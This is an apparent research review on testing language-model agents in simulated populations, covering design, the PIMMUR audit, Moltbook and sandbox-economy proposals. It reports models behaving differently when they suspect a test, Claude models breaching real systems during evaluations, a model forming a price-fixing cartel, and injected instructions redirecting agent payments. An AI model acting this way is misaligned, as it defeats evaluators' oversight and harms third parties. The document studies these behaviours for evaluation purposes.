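Whether this carries over to language-model agents depends on what drives their results. In *Project Sid*, how much agents collected depended heavily on where they started, so giving two models the same starting places would probably help. It might help less in the song experiment, where a model's own early choices can decide the outcome. A researcher can run a few pairs and estimate the correlation before relying on pairing.

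### A minimum design

Researchers should choose the main outcome before they see any results. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) recommends stating for each hypothesis what will change, what will stay fixed and which measures will count as evidence. Wu and Xiao recorded their outcomes in advance and published a list of twelve that failed, were inconclusive or had poorly chosen criteria. In some of their full donation games, nearly every agent gave in every round but the last, and twelve versions of the prompt, including some with different payoffs, did not change that. However many times such a game is run, there is almost no selfishness for a mechanism to punish. A few trial runs can reveal this problem early.

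Running the same prompt more times also cannot correct for a poor choice of prompt. Downes and colleagues rebuilt the two-letter naming game of Ashery and colleagues with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ran eight versions 20 times each. Their baseline prompt, like the original, treated the model as an outside observer predicting a player's choice. Seven of the 20 runs settled on the letter M, with a 95 percent interval from 18 to 57 percent, so the result was indistinguishable from a coin toss even after 20 runs. When the prompt addressed the model as the player, all 20 runs settled on M. That version's interval is narrower, from 84 to 100 percent, but it applies only to that wording.

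A fixed budget therefore goes further when it covers several wordings. With k wordings and r runs of each, the variance of the overall average is

σ²(wording)/k + σ²(run)/(k · r)

Suppose the collapse rate varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and runs of the same wording vary with a standard deviation of 46 points. With 60 runs of one wording, the standard error is about 16 points, nearly all of it from the choice of wording. Splitting the 60 runs evenly across six wordings reduces it to about 8.5 points. Ye and colleagues tested persona formats that moved cooperation by up to 76 points over 30 runs each, which suggests that differences between wordings can be much larger than the 15 points assumed here.

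Testing more measures also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a researcher tests 20 independent measures at the 5 percent level and nothing has really changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each measure would need a p-value of 0.0025 or less. Zheng and colleagues had one main measure and several others, and interaction affected conformity in only one of their two scenarios. They named the questionnaire as the main measure in the paper but did not register that choice elsewhere, so readers cannot check when they made it.

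A developer comparing a candidate model with its predecessor could meet these requirements with 80 runs. It would first define the outcome as collapse of a shared resource within 12 months and decide that a difference between collapse rates of 20 and 50 percent would matter. It would then write eight wordings of the prompt and run each five times per model, using the same seeds for both models and alternating their runs over the same days. Eighty runs take little compute in a short game but a great deal in a town that runs for 15 days. Some further runs in which the agents cannot see or answer one another would show whether interaction causes the collapses.

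If 8 of 40 runs collapse with one model and 20 of 40 with the other, the 95 percent intervals for the collapse rates are about 10 to 35 percent and 35 to 65 percent. These intervals hold only if the 40 runs with each model are independent. If the collapse rate differs widely between wordings, the developer should instead calculate the intervals from the average rate for each of the eight wordings, which will usually make them wider.

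## An audit of 576 agent-society studies

Running a simulation more times does not help if its prompt tells the agents to produce the result. In one simulation of how fake news spreads, the prompt told the agents that people tend to believe whatever fits their existing views, and that they should do the same. Their compliance mainly showed that the model follows instructions. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) reports an audit of 576 studies, from 350 papers published between December 2022 and May 2026, for this flaw and five others. The audit concerns claims about human behavior, so only part of it applies to tests of AI systems.

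### The six criteria

PIMMUR stands for the six criteria in the table. The auditors derived these criteria from a pilot review of 39 papers. Each percentage excludes studies with too little published information to judge.

| Criterion | What a study needs in order to pass | Studies that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents have at least one kind of personal description, such as an age, a personality or a role | 85.4% |
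| Interaction | One agent's output affects another agent | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents act more than once and retain something between rounds | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | The prompts do not steer agents toward the result under study | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | Fewer than three of six language models can infer the study's aim from its instructions | 37.7% |
| Realism | The researchers compare the outcome with human data and not just with a theoretical model | 36.1% |

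91.1 percent of the studies failed at least one criterion, and only 14 met all six. The other 37 or so passed every criterion the auditors could check but lacked information on at least one.

The 91.1 percent figure adds little to the separate pass rates. If the criteria were unrelated, those rates would imply that about 4 percent of studies meet all six and 6 percent meet the last three. The separate rates are more useful because they show where the problems are. Most researchers give their agents some kind of description and let them interact, but far fewer avoid steering them or check the outcome against real people.

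The profile criterion is also easy to meet. Giving the agents roles is enough, even if they all act alike.

### Recognizing the experiment

Experiment recognition is a model's ability to infer that it is in a study, or what the study is testing. To measure whether models could infer the aim, the auditors gave six current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, the original instructions from each study. They then asked each model to set the instructions aside, say whether those instructions replicated a known social experiment, and name the phenomenon under study. Three language models judged the answers.

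On average, the six models identified the aim in 65.2 percent of cases, from 60 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 to 72 percent for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The rate varied much more by type of study than by model.

| Type of study | Cases in which a model identified the aim |
|---|---|
| Bargaining over how to divide something | 95% |
| Public goods and shared resources | 91% |
| Conformity and peer influence | 84% |
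| Markets and prices | 62% |
| Open-ended societies | 25% |
| Crowd movement | 8% |

Games like GovSim's lake are therefore among the easiest to recognize. An open-ended town like Smallville has no single hypothesis to guess, and 87.5 percent of such studies passed the unawareness criterion. That percentage probably represents seven of eight studies, since the audit included only ten of this type and some did not publish their prompts.

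In the pilot review, five older models, including GPT-4o, had recognized the aim in 50.8 percent of cases. The auditors conclude that the problem grows as models become more capable. That is plausible, but the pilot covered a smaller and different set of papers, so the newer set may contain experiments that are easier to recognize. Running the older models on the newer set would settle the question.

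The auditors' test shows only what a model can work out when asked. A model may never consider the question while it is playing a fisherman. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that similar tests do not reveal whether the model recognized the situation while answering the original prompt.

### Five experiments run again

To see whether the flaws affect results, the auditors reran five published simulations, first in their original form and then with a corrected design.

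The first was the fake-news simulation, in which 30 agents, all running on GPT-3.5, discussed a false story for 20 rounds. An average of 56 percent believed the story at the end when instructed to favor information that fits existing beliefs, compared with 33 percent without that instruction. The 95 percent interval for the difference is 11.5 to 35.1 points. A gap of 16 points remained after the auditors reworded both prompts, so the result was not just a reaction to a change in wording.

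The agents' written reasoning supports the same explanation. Agents given the instruction repeated it and endorsed the story, while those without it often asked for independent verification. When the story contradicted basic science, such as a claim about hurricanes at the equator, nearly every run without the instruction ended in complete disbelief within five rounds. The corrected simulation may therefore be no better as a model of people, who don't all reject such stories so quickly.

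Social balance theory predicts that groups of three settle into balanced patterns, such as three friends, or two friends with a common enemy. In the original simulation, each agent was told who liked whom and asked whether its next opinion would be positive or negative. In the new version, the agents had distinct personalities, talked to one another and described their opinions in their own words, which software then classified as positive or negative. The share of balanced groups fell from 61 to 34 percent across 640 runs of each version on Llama 3 70B.

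The auditors also tested the changes separately. Conversation alone had almost no effect, and diverse personalities lowered the share by 14 points. The change meant to keep agents unaware of the theory lowered it by 26 points, but it also left agents to infer each other's relationships from conversation. They may fail to infer that two others are enemies, and then they cannot respond to the conflict whether or not they know the theory. Agents in the original version often cited the theory in their reasoning, which is some direct evidence that they recognized it. A cleaner test would state the relationships and disguise only the theory.

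In the telephone game, 15 agents passed a message along a chain. The original prompt asked each agent to retell it "in your own words as accurately as possible". When the auditors removed the last four words, the meaning drifted significantly faster. They found no significant difference between removing the words and asking for an inaccurate retelling, but the p-value was 0.079, so this is weak evidence that the two have the same effect.

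The herding experiment tested whether an agent abandons its answer to a multiple-choice question when others disagree. The original prompt listed the others' answers, while in the new version the agent learned them in a short conversation. GPT-4o mini was given 2,152 questions, and the odds that it would switch were 1.54 times as high in the original version as in the new one. If 30 percent of agents switched after a conversation, for example, about 40 percent would switch after reading the list.

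The original pattern reappeared only in the fifth experiment, on network growth. In the original version, new agents joined one at a time and chose friends from a list that showed how many connections each member had. A few members became hubs with far more connections than the rest. In the new version, each newcomer talked to every existing member and chose friends based on its impressions, without seeing how many connections they had. Hubs still formed, and the auditors could not statistically distinguish the two patterns.

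The network had to shrink from 2,500 agents to 300 because the number of conversations grows much faster than the number of agents. A network of 300 agents has about 45,000 conversations, while one of 2,500 would have more than 3 million. The smaller network also makes it harder to detect a difference between the two versions.

### How much weight the audit can bear

According to the paper's abstract, the collective phenomena "often vanish or reverse" once researchers follow the principles. That claim is too strong for these five experiments. A third of the agents still believed the fake news, a third of the groups were still balanced, and the network kept its hubs. The re-runs do show that an effect can depend heavily on a sentence in the prompt or on how agents receive information.

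The five re-runs do not show how often this happens across the 576 studies, because the auditors chose papers that broke the minimal-control or unawareness criterion, claimed their simulations resembled human behavior and had released complete code. The auditors name the model for four of the re-runs, and all four used models from 2023 or 2024. They report no comparison between their corrected versions and human data, so it is unclear whether the corrections brought the simulations closer to human behavior.

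Language models did much of the classification for the audit. Their majority decision on which papers to include matched that of human reviewers on 97 of 100 records, but they were less reliable at judging whether a prompt steers the agents. On a sample of 33 simulations, their agreement with a human verdict averaged 0.49 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The models also differed from one another. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 72 percent of all prompts as steering the agents, Gemini 3.7 Flash flagged 27 percent, and the average for the six models was 50.6 percent.

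The models often counted a personality description as steering when human experts did not, so the real share of steering prompts may be lower than reported. It could also be higher if, as the auditors suspect, studies with unpublished prompts break the rules more often. "About half" is a reasonable summary, but the figure is not accurate to a decimal place.

### The same criteria in a test of AI systems

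The auditors state that their principles do not apply to studies of how a particular group of machines behaves. A developer testing a candidate model in a population is running such a study, but several of the criteria are still useful.

The same interaction criterion applies. If an agent reads a fixed statement that ten other agents chose option A, it is still taking a single-agent test.

The rule against steering also applies to tests of AI systems, but it permits different instructions there. The auditors object to an instruction if the simulation could run without it but the result would probably disappear. In a test of AI systems, such an instruction is legitimate if real customers would give it. A seller might well tell a pricing agent to maximize long-run profit, as Keppo and colleagues did, so the high prices that followed are a relevant finding. Anchor's role text in Emergence World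 included an instruction to manufacture conflict, which few customers would give, so any conflict Anchor causes is weak evidence about the model.

Giving every agent a different personality can make a test of AI systems worse. If a company plans to release thousands of copies of an assistant with the same instructions, the agents in the test should be just as alike. Their memory should also match the product's, so an assistant that forgets each conversation after release should forget it in the simulation too.

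Open-ended societies may have difficulty with realism, which in a test of AI systems means matching records of deployed agents. None of those in the audit met the realism criterion, though nearly all met the one for unawareness. The two results may be connected, because a society without a specific hypothesis gives a model little to guess but also makes few predictions to check against records.

Other researchers have begun to use the criteria as a checklist. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), a later simulation study, audits its own design against them. Its prompts leave out words that could reveal the study's aim, such as "gaming" and "exploitability", and the software keeps the true state of the simulated world out of every prompt. Removing such words is sensible, but a model can recognize a shared-resource game from the rules alone, so a developer should also show the prompts to the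 candidate model and ask it to name the study's aim.

A developer has fewer remedies than a social scientist if the model being tested recognizes the study. The auditors suggest that researchers who study people could use models trained only on historical texts, such as Talkie-13B, which should contain no information about experiments devised later. A developer cannot switch models this way because it has to test the one it plans to release.

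### Knowing that the world is simulated

Guessing what a study measures is different from recognizing that its world is simulated. An agent in a simulated town may infer from its energy meter that the town is artificial without working out what the researchers are counting. A shopping agent may recognize a seller's final offer as an ultimatum game while spending a customer's real money. Recognizing the simulation is probably the more serious problem for a safety test. A model might behave well only because it suspects a test, or badly because it infers that nobody can get hurt.

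Models have at least some ability to make this distinction. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models. The best classifier for each model scored above 0.7 at separating test prompts from ordinary ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But a difference in internal activity may not affect what the model does.

The evidence on how awareness of being tested affects conduct is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* summarizes two experiments from 2025. Abdelnabi and Salem artificially changed models' awareness of being in a test, which altered their safety-related behavior, though the size and direction of the effect varied between models. Schoen and colleagues added or removed reasoning about being in a test, which changed how often models acted covertly. Because the researchers manipulated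 awareness directly, these experiments are better evidence of causation than a correlation would be.

*SayDo* (2026) reports a correlation between suspicion of a test and safer behavior in a model controlling simulated robots. In hazardous tasks where the model acted step by step and saw the results, its visible reasoning showed suspicion of a test in only 6 percent of episodes, although the camera images did not look like photographs. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was suspicious, 24 percent of its episodes were unsafe, compared with 39 percent of the others. Suspicion may have made the model more careful, or some hazards may have been so obvious that they looked like a test and were also easy to avoid. In one episode, the model noted that it was in a simulated test where refusal might be the correct answer, but it still carried out the operator's instruction.

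A simulated market may show the opposite effect. Radio Royal, a local radio site, reported in 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had organized a price-fixing cartel while competing with vending machines run by other models. Researchers at Andon Labs think the model had probably worked out that the market was simulated and misbehaved partly for that reason. This is a conjecture, since the model was also told to do whatever it takes, which alone could explain the cartel.

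Awareness of being tested may affect models differently depending on what they think the test is for. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) links compliance to the belief that a request is a test of capabilities. A model that interprets the same request as a test of safety might refuse. The paper therefore recommends that evaluators report these interpretations separately rather than rely on a single rate of awareness. In a simulated society, an agent's guess about the simulation's purpose can affect its behavior even after it has concluded that the world is artificial.

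Telling agents that their world is simulated would remove the uncertainty, but a model may then treat real targets as fictional. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations. The models were told in their instructions that the environment was simulated and had no internet access, according to Tarre's *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (2026). Paganini's *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (2026) reports that the three models involved each behaved differently once there was evidence that the targets were real.

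*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes suspicion caused by a simulation's environment from suspicion caused by its task. Copying real product pages and message logs would make a simulated shop harder to detect. But governing a town would be an unusual task for a model however detailed the simulation was, and a model that knew how companies use AI would have good reason to be suspicious.

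The developer can also tell the agents in half of the runs that their world is simulated and measure how much this changes their behavior. Some agents in the other runs will suspect it anyway, so the comparison may understate the effect. To find these agents, the developer could score transcripts on the seven-point scale in *Value Leakage* (2026), where any explicit mention of a possible test, even a tentative one, counts as moderate awareness. One agent can pass its suspicion to the others in a message, so the developer should compare whole runs in which suspicion appeared with runs in which it did not.

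## What the sandboxes foresaw of Moltbook

Moltbook is a public online forum that resembles Reddit, except that AI agents post, comment and vote while people are only supposed to watch. It opened in late January 2026, and researchers could soon compare what agents had done in sandboxes with what they did on a real website, where there was no simulation for them to recognize. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) reports that Chirper, an older agent-only network, had about 65,000 agents. Moltbook was far larger and open to agents of any kind.

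### How agents joined and how many there were

Moltbook's agents typically run on OpenClaw, a free program that operates an agent from its owner's computer. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), the owner installs Moltbook as an add-on, and every 30 minutes the agent downloads a checklist from the platform and follows it. It looks at the feed, may comment, may post, and then stops. The owner also writes files that set the agent's personality, beliefs and posting rules (*When Agents Talk*, 2026). Agents find each other through the shared feed and through topical communities called submolts.

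An agent could join Moltbook with a single request to the server. Zerhoudi and colleagues write that a person then had to confirm the agent by email and by posting on X, but *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes the link to a person as optional.

The size of the forum depends on what one counts. Moltbook at one point claimed more than 2.8 million agents on its homepage. When the figure was 1.5 million, the security company Wiz found only about 17,000 human accounts behind those agents, according to *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026). Most registered agents never wrote anything. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026) counted 183,565 accounts that had posted or commented by July 31. Meta bought the platform in March, according to a Reuters report that Zerhoudi and colleagues cite.

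### What earlier simulations had suggested

In Smallville (2023), agents passed on news of a party, and several guests turned up. The agents were also excessively polite. *Project Sid* (2024) reported that its Minecraft agents spread a religion. In OASIS (2024), agents went along with an existing downvote on a comment, and in the letter experiments of Ashery and colleagues (2024), populations settled on shared conventions. The technology forum that Tomašević and colleagues simulated in 2025 was closest to Moltbook in format, although it was meant to imitate people.

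None of these projects set out to forecast an open forum for agents, and the studies of Moltbook do not test any prediction published before it opened. The comparison therefore relies on hindsight, which makes agreement easy to find because, among so many simulations, a few will resemble almost any outcome.

### Religion, news and good manners

Within days of the launch, agents were posting about "Crustafarianism", a religion built around crustaceans. It is unclear who started it, though it looks strikingly similar to what happened in *Project Sid*. Li traced six viral themes, and none began with an account he could class as clearly autonomous. Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026), in *Let There Be Claws*, treat the religion as a viral template and conclude that public data cannot show how much of it came from people. So religious talk spread among agents, but there is no good evidence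 that they invented a religion without prompting.

News also spread. On February 9, messages for a token-trading scheme called mbc-20 flooded the forum. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counted 356,389, or 96 percent of that day's posts. Agents discussed the scheme in ordinary language in 90 communities unrelated to cryptocurrency, 60 of which had received none of the token messages.

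The news probably spread differently than in Smallville, where agents told each other about the party in conversation. Li found that 85.9 percent of first contacts between agents came through new posts in the feed, so an agent could learn about the flood without another agent telling it directly. None of these studies measured whether agents could agree on a plan and carry it out later, as the party guests did. The most obvious coordination came from four accounts that wrote 32 percent of all comments in Li's data, posting less than a second apart. That suggests one operator running scripts rather than four agents cooperating.

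Moltbook's agents rarely quarreled, like Smallville's residents. This may be the closest match between the two, though few people would have listed it as a prediction. In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) ran an emotion classifier on posts from the first 12 days, and anger was the strongest emotion in only 63 of them, or 0.03 percent. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that only 0.01 percent of comments contradicted the post above them. But 64.6 percent did not support, dispute or rephrase the post, so agents avoided arguments partly by not responding to what others had written.

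### Conversations that did not form

By the end of Smallville's two days, most pairs of agents knew of each other, but on Moltbook most contact went one way. Researchers measure this with reciprocity, the share of links that run in both directions. If agent A comments on B's post, that creates a link from A to B, which is reciprocal if B has also replied to A. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) reports the earliest of the four measurements in the table.

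| Study | Period in 2026 | Accounts | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | January 27–31 | 6,159 | 19.7% |
| Price and colleagues | January 28–February 8 | 15,083 | About 1% |
| Feng and colleagues | January 27–February 28 | 148,335 | 2.9% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | January 27–March 9 | About 121,000 | 3.3% |

Zerhoudi and colleagues give 30 to 60 percent as the usual range for human online communities. They also cite 22 percent for Twitter, but that figure is based on follows rather than replies.

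Both the 19.7 and the 3.3 percent come from the same formula, which doubles the number of mutual pairs and divides by the number of links. Holtz's network had 70,145 links, and its totals imply 6,899 mutual pairs. The network of Zerhoudi and colleagues had 1,151,825 links and 18,855 mutual pairs. Reciprocity may have dropped because the forum grew quickly and filled with scripted accounts. Incomplete data probably also contributed to the drop. Zerhoudi and colleagues could collect only some of the replies to comments, and Price and colleagues could collect none, so both papers' figures are likely too low.

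Other measurements indicate that agents rarely conversed. In Holtz's data, 93.5 percent of comments received no reply. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that over 40 days, no comment received a reply in 85.6 percent of threads with comments, and 91.4 percent of authors never commented under their own post. On Reddit, authors take part in roughly 30 to 40 percent of their own threads. When a Moltbook post received comments, the first usually came within a minute.

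Much of the text was also copied. Exact duplicates made up 34.1 percent of the messages Holtz collected, and seven templates accounted for 16.1 percent. Of the posts Feng and colleagues studied, 30.4 percent had a title that appeared at least three times. Popular messages on Moltbook spread word for word, whereas agents in Smallville retold news in their own words and sometimes embellished it.

The simulated forum of Tomašević and colleagues resembled Moltbook more closely than Smallville did in one respect, because its users had no memory and rarely returned to the same partners. Moltbook's agents may also have lacked memory. Zerhoudi and colleagues state that they kept none between sessions, although *When Agents Talk* lists a memory file among those that owners set up. However, the simulation produced fewer dominant users than even a human forum has, while on Moltbook four accounts could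 write a third of the comments.

### A check against six months of Reddit

Most of these studies cover only the first days or weeks, so the unusual patterns could have arisen because the website was new. Di Ciocco and colleagues collected 3.25 million posts and 17.7 million comments from January 28 to July 31, 2026, and compared them with a similar six months of Reddit in 2008, just after Reddit began letting users create their own communities.

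They confirm the lack of mutual contact by sorting groups of three users according to who commented on whom, though they give no overall percentage for it. Groups in which one user commented on two others who had no contact with each other were more common on Moltbook than on Reddit. Most patterns with replies in both directions, or with chains of comments, were more common on Reddit. Moltbook had about 5.5 comments per post and Reddit had 2.9, but only 25 percent of Moltbook's active accounts ever commented, compared with 41 percent on Reddit.

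The longer record changes two early conclusions. Li, Li and Zhou wrote in February that activity had settled at a high level, but the number of posts kept falling through July, whereas early Reddit grew. They also found that posts remained varied rather than converging on a few topics, but Di Ciocco and colleagues found that Moltbook's communities were less distinct from one another than Reddit's and became more alike toward the end of the period. Over time, the content of communities also matched their names less well. Because this analysis used only post titles, templated titles could explain part of the similarity.

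Early comparisons of network structure are harder to interpret. Holtz found that more than 97 percent of agents in the reply network were connected, with an average of 2.91 steps between them. Such short paths are typical of human networks, but they also occur in many networks that are not social. Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, used data from February 2 and found about as many links as in a human network with the same number of members. They also found unusually high clustering, meaning that two agents linked to the same agent are often linked to each other.

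The clustering result depends on the measure. Holtz got a high value, 0.470, by averaging over agents and a low one, 0.043, by counting over the whole network. A network in which a few hubs connect many minor accounts can produce both. Hou and Ji's formula is for the whole network, so their high value is hard to reconcile with Holtz's low one from two days earlier.

### Votes and feedback

OASIS had suggested that agents would copy each other's votes, and votes on Moltbook were concentrated. Price and colleagues measured inequality between accounts with the Gini index, on which 1 means that one account has everything, and found 0.601 for posts and 0.992 for upvotes. This is consistent with herding, but it could also have arisen because early accounts had more time to collect votes and the feed displayed popular posts more prominently. A test of herding would have to give randomly chosen posts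 an extra vote. Researchers did this on a human platform and found that one upvote made further upvotes 32 percent more likely.

Agents also had little opportunity to herd the way OASIS described, because they seldom voted on comments. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 97.3 percent of 6.7 million comments had no upvotes. The platform's instructions encouraged agents to upvote good posts, but this had little effect until upvoting became an explicit step in the checklist. OASIS, by contrast, included voting in its list of actions from the start.

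Li, Li and Zhou ranked agents by the attention they received each day and found that the top names kept changing. A few lasting leaders would have been better evidence that popularity feeds on itself. When the researchers asked in posts who was influential, the replies did not converge on anyone, and some referred to accounts or posts that did not exist.

The studies appear to disagree on whether feedback changed the agents. Li, Li and Zhou divided each agent's posts into groups of ten and found that the next ten were no more similar to the most upvoted posts than to the least upvoted ones. Shuffling the votes at random gave almost the same result. Commenting on a post also had no measurable effect on what an agent wrote later. But Feng and colleagues found that agents posted more after their most upvoted post, and that their posts then moved further from the personality in their profile.

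Both could be true, since an agent can write more without writing about what earned it votes. But votes may not have caused the increase in posting. If an agent's posts had a better chance of attracting votes in the forum's first days, before many new accounts joined, its most popular post would tend to be an early one, and most of its posts would come later whether or not votes influenced it. Shuffling the votes, as Li, Li and Zhou did, would show how much of the increase remains. For now, the evidence that agents learned from the community is weak.

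### Conventions and risky instructions

Feng and colleagues looked for conventions in 189 communities with at least 100 posts each. They grouped similar posts and had a language model judge whether each group followed a clear norm. In 130 communities, at least one group did. But many of these norms were fixed formats that token messages had to follow for the trading scheme to work.

Ashery and colleagues' agents reached agreement by meeting repeatedly and remembering the results. Similar posts on Moltbook can have simpler causes, such as a shared model, a shared template or the same instructions. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026), which uses data up to May 6, attributes the distinctive language of communities to the agents they attract rather than to agents adapting after they join. Moltbook had conventions, but these studies do not show that they formed as the letter experiments suggested.

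The evidence that agents defended norms is somewhat better. Of the 886 posts that discussed the token flood in unrelated communities, 305 were complaints, for example that the feed had filled with meaningless code. But a complaint may reflect what the underlying model was trained to say about spam rather than a norm the community developed.

Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, studied a more dangerous kind of post, one that could lead another agent to act. They found instruction-like language in 18.4 percent of 39,026 posts, and these posts drew a higher share of warnings than other posts. The 18.4 percent includes harmless advice, because a post qualified if it contained a single word or phrase from a list that included "use", "should" and "how to". The finding about warnings rests on only 5,712 comments and on keyword matching. Manik and Wang also had no information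 on whether any agent followed the instructions.

Simulations had already shown part of this risk. In Magentic Marketplace (2025), hidden instructions redirected all payments made by some models. An early analysis cited by Li found such instructions in 2.6 percent of Moltbook content, and *When Agents Talk* describes people who got around the checks on agents to post these instructions in bulk. Nobody knows how often the attack succeeded on Moltbook.

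### What the simulations had left out

Moltbook's agents had owners who could rewrite their personalities or tell them what to post at any time, whereas the researchers who set up the earlier simulations mostly left their agents alone afterward. In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), owners of distinctive agents described configuring and steering them. The platform does not record whether a person drafted or edited a post. Price and colleagues found that 54.8 percent of posts appeared during six hours of the day, which could mean that people were prompting their agents or that owners switched their computers off at night.

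The simulations also had no fake accounts. On Moltbook, one person with a simple script could register thousands of agents, so the number of accounts was a poor measure of the number of independent participants. People could also pose as agents. An unsecured database let outsiders post under any agent's name, according to an investigation by the news site 404 Media that Li cites. Some of the screenshots that made Moltbook famous came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed.

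The same security hole took the forum offline for about 44 hours. Agents also created risks themselves by posting secrets publicly. Brach and colleagues found passwords, access keys and the phrases that unlock cryptocurrency wallets in public posts. An agent in Smallville had no real accounts, so it could not leak anything comparable. A sandbox could test for such leaks by giving agents fake credentials and checking whether they publish them.

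Money also changed what agents posted. Token messages made up 57.2 percent of posts in Feng and colleagues' data, and the most frequent duplicates in Holtz's data included advertisements for a cryptocurrency. Some sandboxes had simulated sellers who lied or groups with malicious aims, but the town, the game world and the naming games gave nobody a reason to fill them with advertising.

Finally, anyone could join or leave Moltbook. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.7 percent of agents that had acted at least five times had gone silent by the end of the 40-day study period. But *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) found that 13.1 percent of authors were active on every day of a 15-day period. Smallville's residents could not move away, which is partly why they could become acquainted. Tomašević and colleagues did let users join and leave, but at rates taken from a human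 forum.

What agents write on a public site may also end up in the training data of later models, which would not happen with a closed sandbox. Brach and colleagues tested the effect of such training by training a Qwen model on Moltbook posts. Its score on a test of truthfulness fell from 36.6 to 18.7 percent. Training on the same amount of Reddit text lowered it to 21.4 percent, so most of the drop was not specific to agent-written text.

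### Whether human interference excuses the misses

A defender of the simulations could argue that Moltbook does not count because people interfered with it too much. If so, the agents that people left alone should have behaved more like those in the sandboxes. Li tried to identify such agents from the timing of their posts. An agent that follows a schedule should post at regular intervals, while a person who prompts it now and then makes the intervals irregular. He measured this with the coefficient of variation:

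CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

He classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1 as under human influence, and the rest as unclear. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts between late January and mid-February, 15.3 percent fell in the first group and 54.8 percent in the second.

Threads that autonomous accounts started kept the character of the original post only slightly longer than threads that people had apparently started. Li estimated that this character halved after 0.72 levels of replies in the autonomous threads and 0.58 in the others, so both had lost more than half of it after one level. Autonomous agents also had 23 times less reciprocity than human networks. Human interference therefore does not seem to be the main reason conversations failed to form.

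This test depends on the classification, which has serious problems. Zerhoudi and colleagues interpret irregular timing as a sign of automation. Among the 100 busiest agents still active at the end of their study, 99 posted irregularly, in rapid bursts followed by pauses, and the busiest had a median gap of 0.012 seconds between actions, which is faster than any person can type. A person can also steer an agent completely through its personality file while it posts exactly on schedule.

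The shutdown could also distort the measure. An agent that posted exactly every four hours, with 20 such gaps and one 44-hour gap while the site was down, would have a CoV of 1.44. That would put it in the human group unless the calculation left out the shutdown. The figure of 54.8 percent is therefore not a reliable estimate of how many agents people were steering.

The checklist is a more convincing explanation for the lack of conversation. Smallville's scaffold generated whole conversations between agents, while Moltbook's had the agent look at the feed, perhaps write something and stop. Behavior often changed as soon as the platform changed the checklist. Zerhoudi and colleagues link a redesign after March 1 to a halving of daily posts. They also attribute a sudden drop in comments around February 11 to new instructions, but *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* notes that the platform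 restricted data access after February 10, so researchers may have seen a smaller share of the comments.

If the checklist is the main cause, Smallville was misleading because its software differed from what people later deployed, and a sandbox that used OpenClaw and the platform's own checklist might have predicted the flat threads. It would not have needed millions of agents, since the pattern was already visible among the 6,159 that Holtz studied.

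Anyone who dismisses the missing conversations because people interfered must also dismiss the invented religion for the same reason, and then little remains of the apparent successes. Agents in ordinary use will also have owners, spammers and attackers, so a simulation that predicts behavior only in their absence is of limited use to a developer who wants to know what will happen after release.

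Human interference makes Moltbook a poor test of how AI systems behave among themselves. Hou and Ji call it a hybrid of people and AI, not a self-organizing AI society. Di Ciocco and colleagues did not know which models, prompts or memory systems most of the agents used, so nobody can tell whether the low reciprocity comes from a few models, all of them or the checklist. Moltbook is also a single run, with no second forum opened under the same conditions. It can show that a sandbox missed something important, but not what a population of one particular model would have done on its own.

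## Proposals to run candidate models in a population before release

Researchers could study Moltbook's population only after its agents were in public use. Several proposals call for such studies before release, when a developer can still change the model or hold it back. The two most detailed proposals don't specify how long a test should last or which result should stop a release.

### Sandbox economies and mixed populations

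*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, suggests that artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that can do any task people routinely do, may first emerge from a network of specialized agents rather than a single model. These agents would pass work to one another. To write a financial report, for example, one agent might find company filings, a second extract the figures, a third analyze them and a fourth combine the results. If none of the four could do the whole job, testing each one separately would not reveal what the group can do.

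Their remedy is a "sandbox economy", a market for agents that is separate from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. A sealed market would offer the strongest protection but be less realistic. Tomašev and colleagues consider a semi-open one more practical, with monitoring on every channel to the outside and human approval for actions that affect real systems. But each channel that adds realism could also let harm out. Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, in which Claude models reached the systems of three real organizations, show that this is a practical problem.

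Before entering the market, agents would have to meet minimum standards, including resistance to manipulation and a reliable way for authorized people to stop them. They would receive certificates, which they would have to renew as tests improved. Testers would attack agents both individually and in groups. Automatic "circuit breakers" would slow or halt activity if, for instance, the number of transactions suddenly jumped.

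Most of these measures control agents that are already at work. A circuit breaker, for example, stops a market, not the release of a model. The entry standards are closest to a test before release, but they apply to agents one at a time. Tomašev and colleagues don't specify a population size, a run length or what result would count as a failure.

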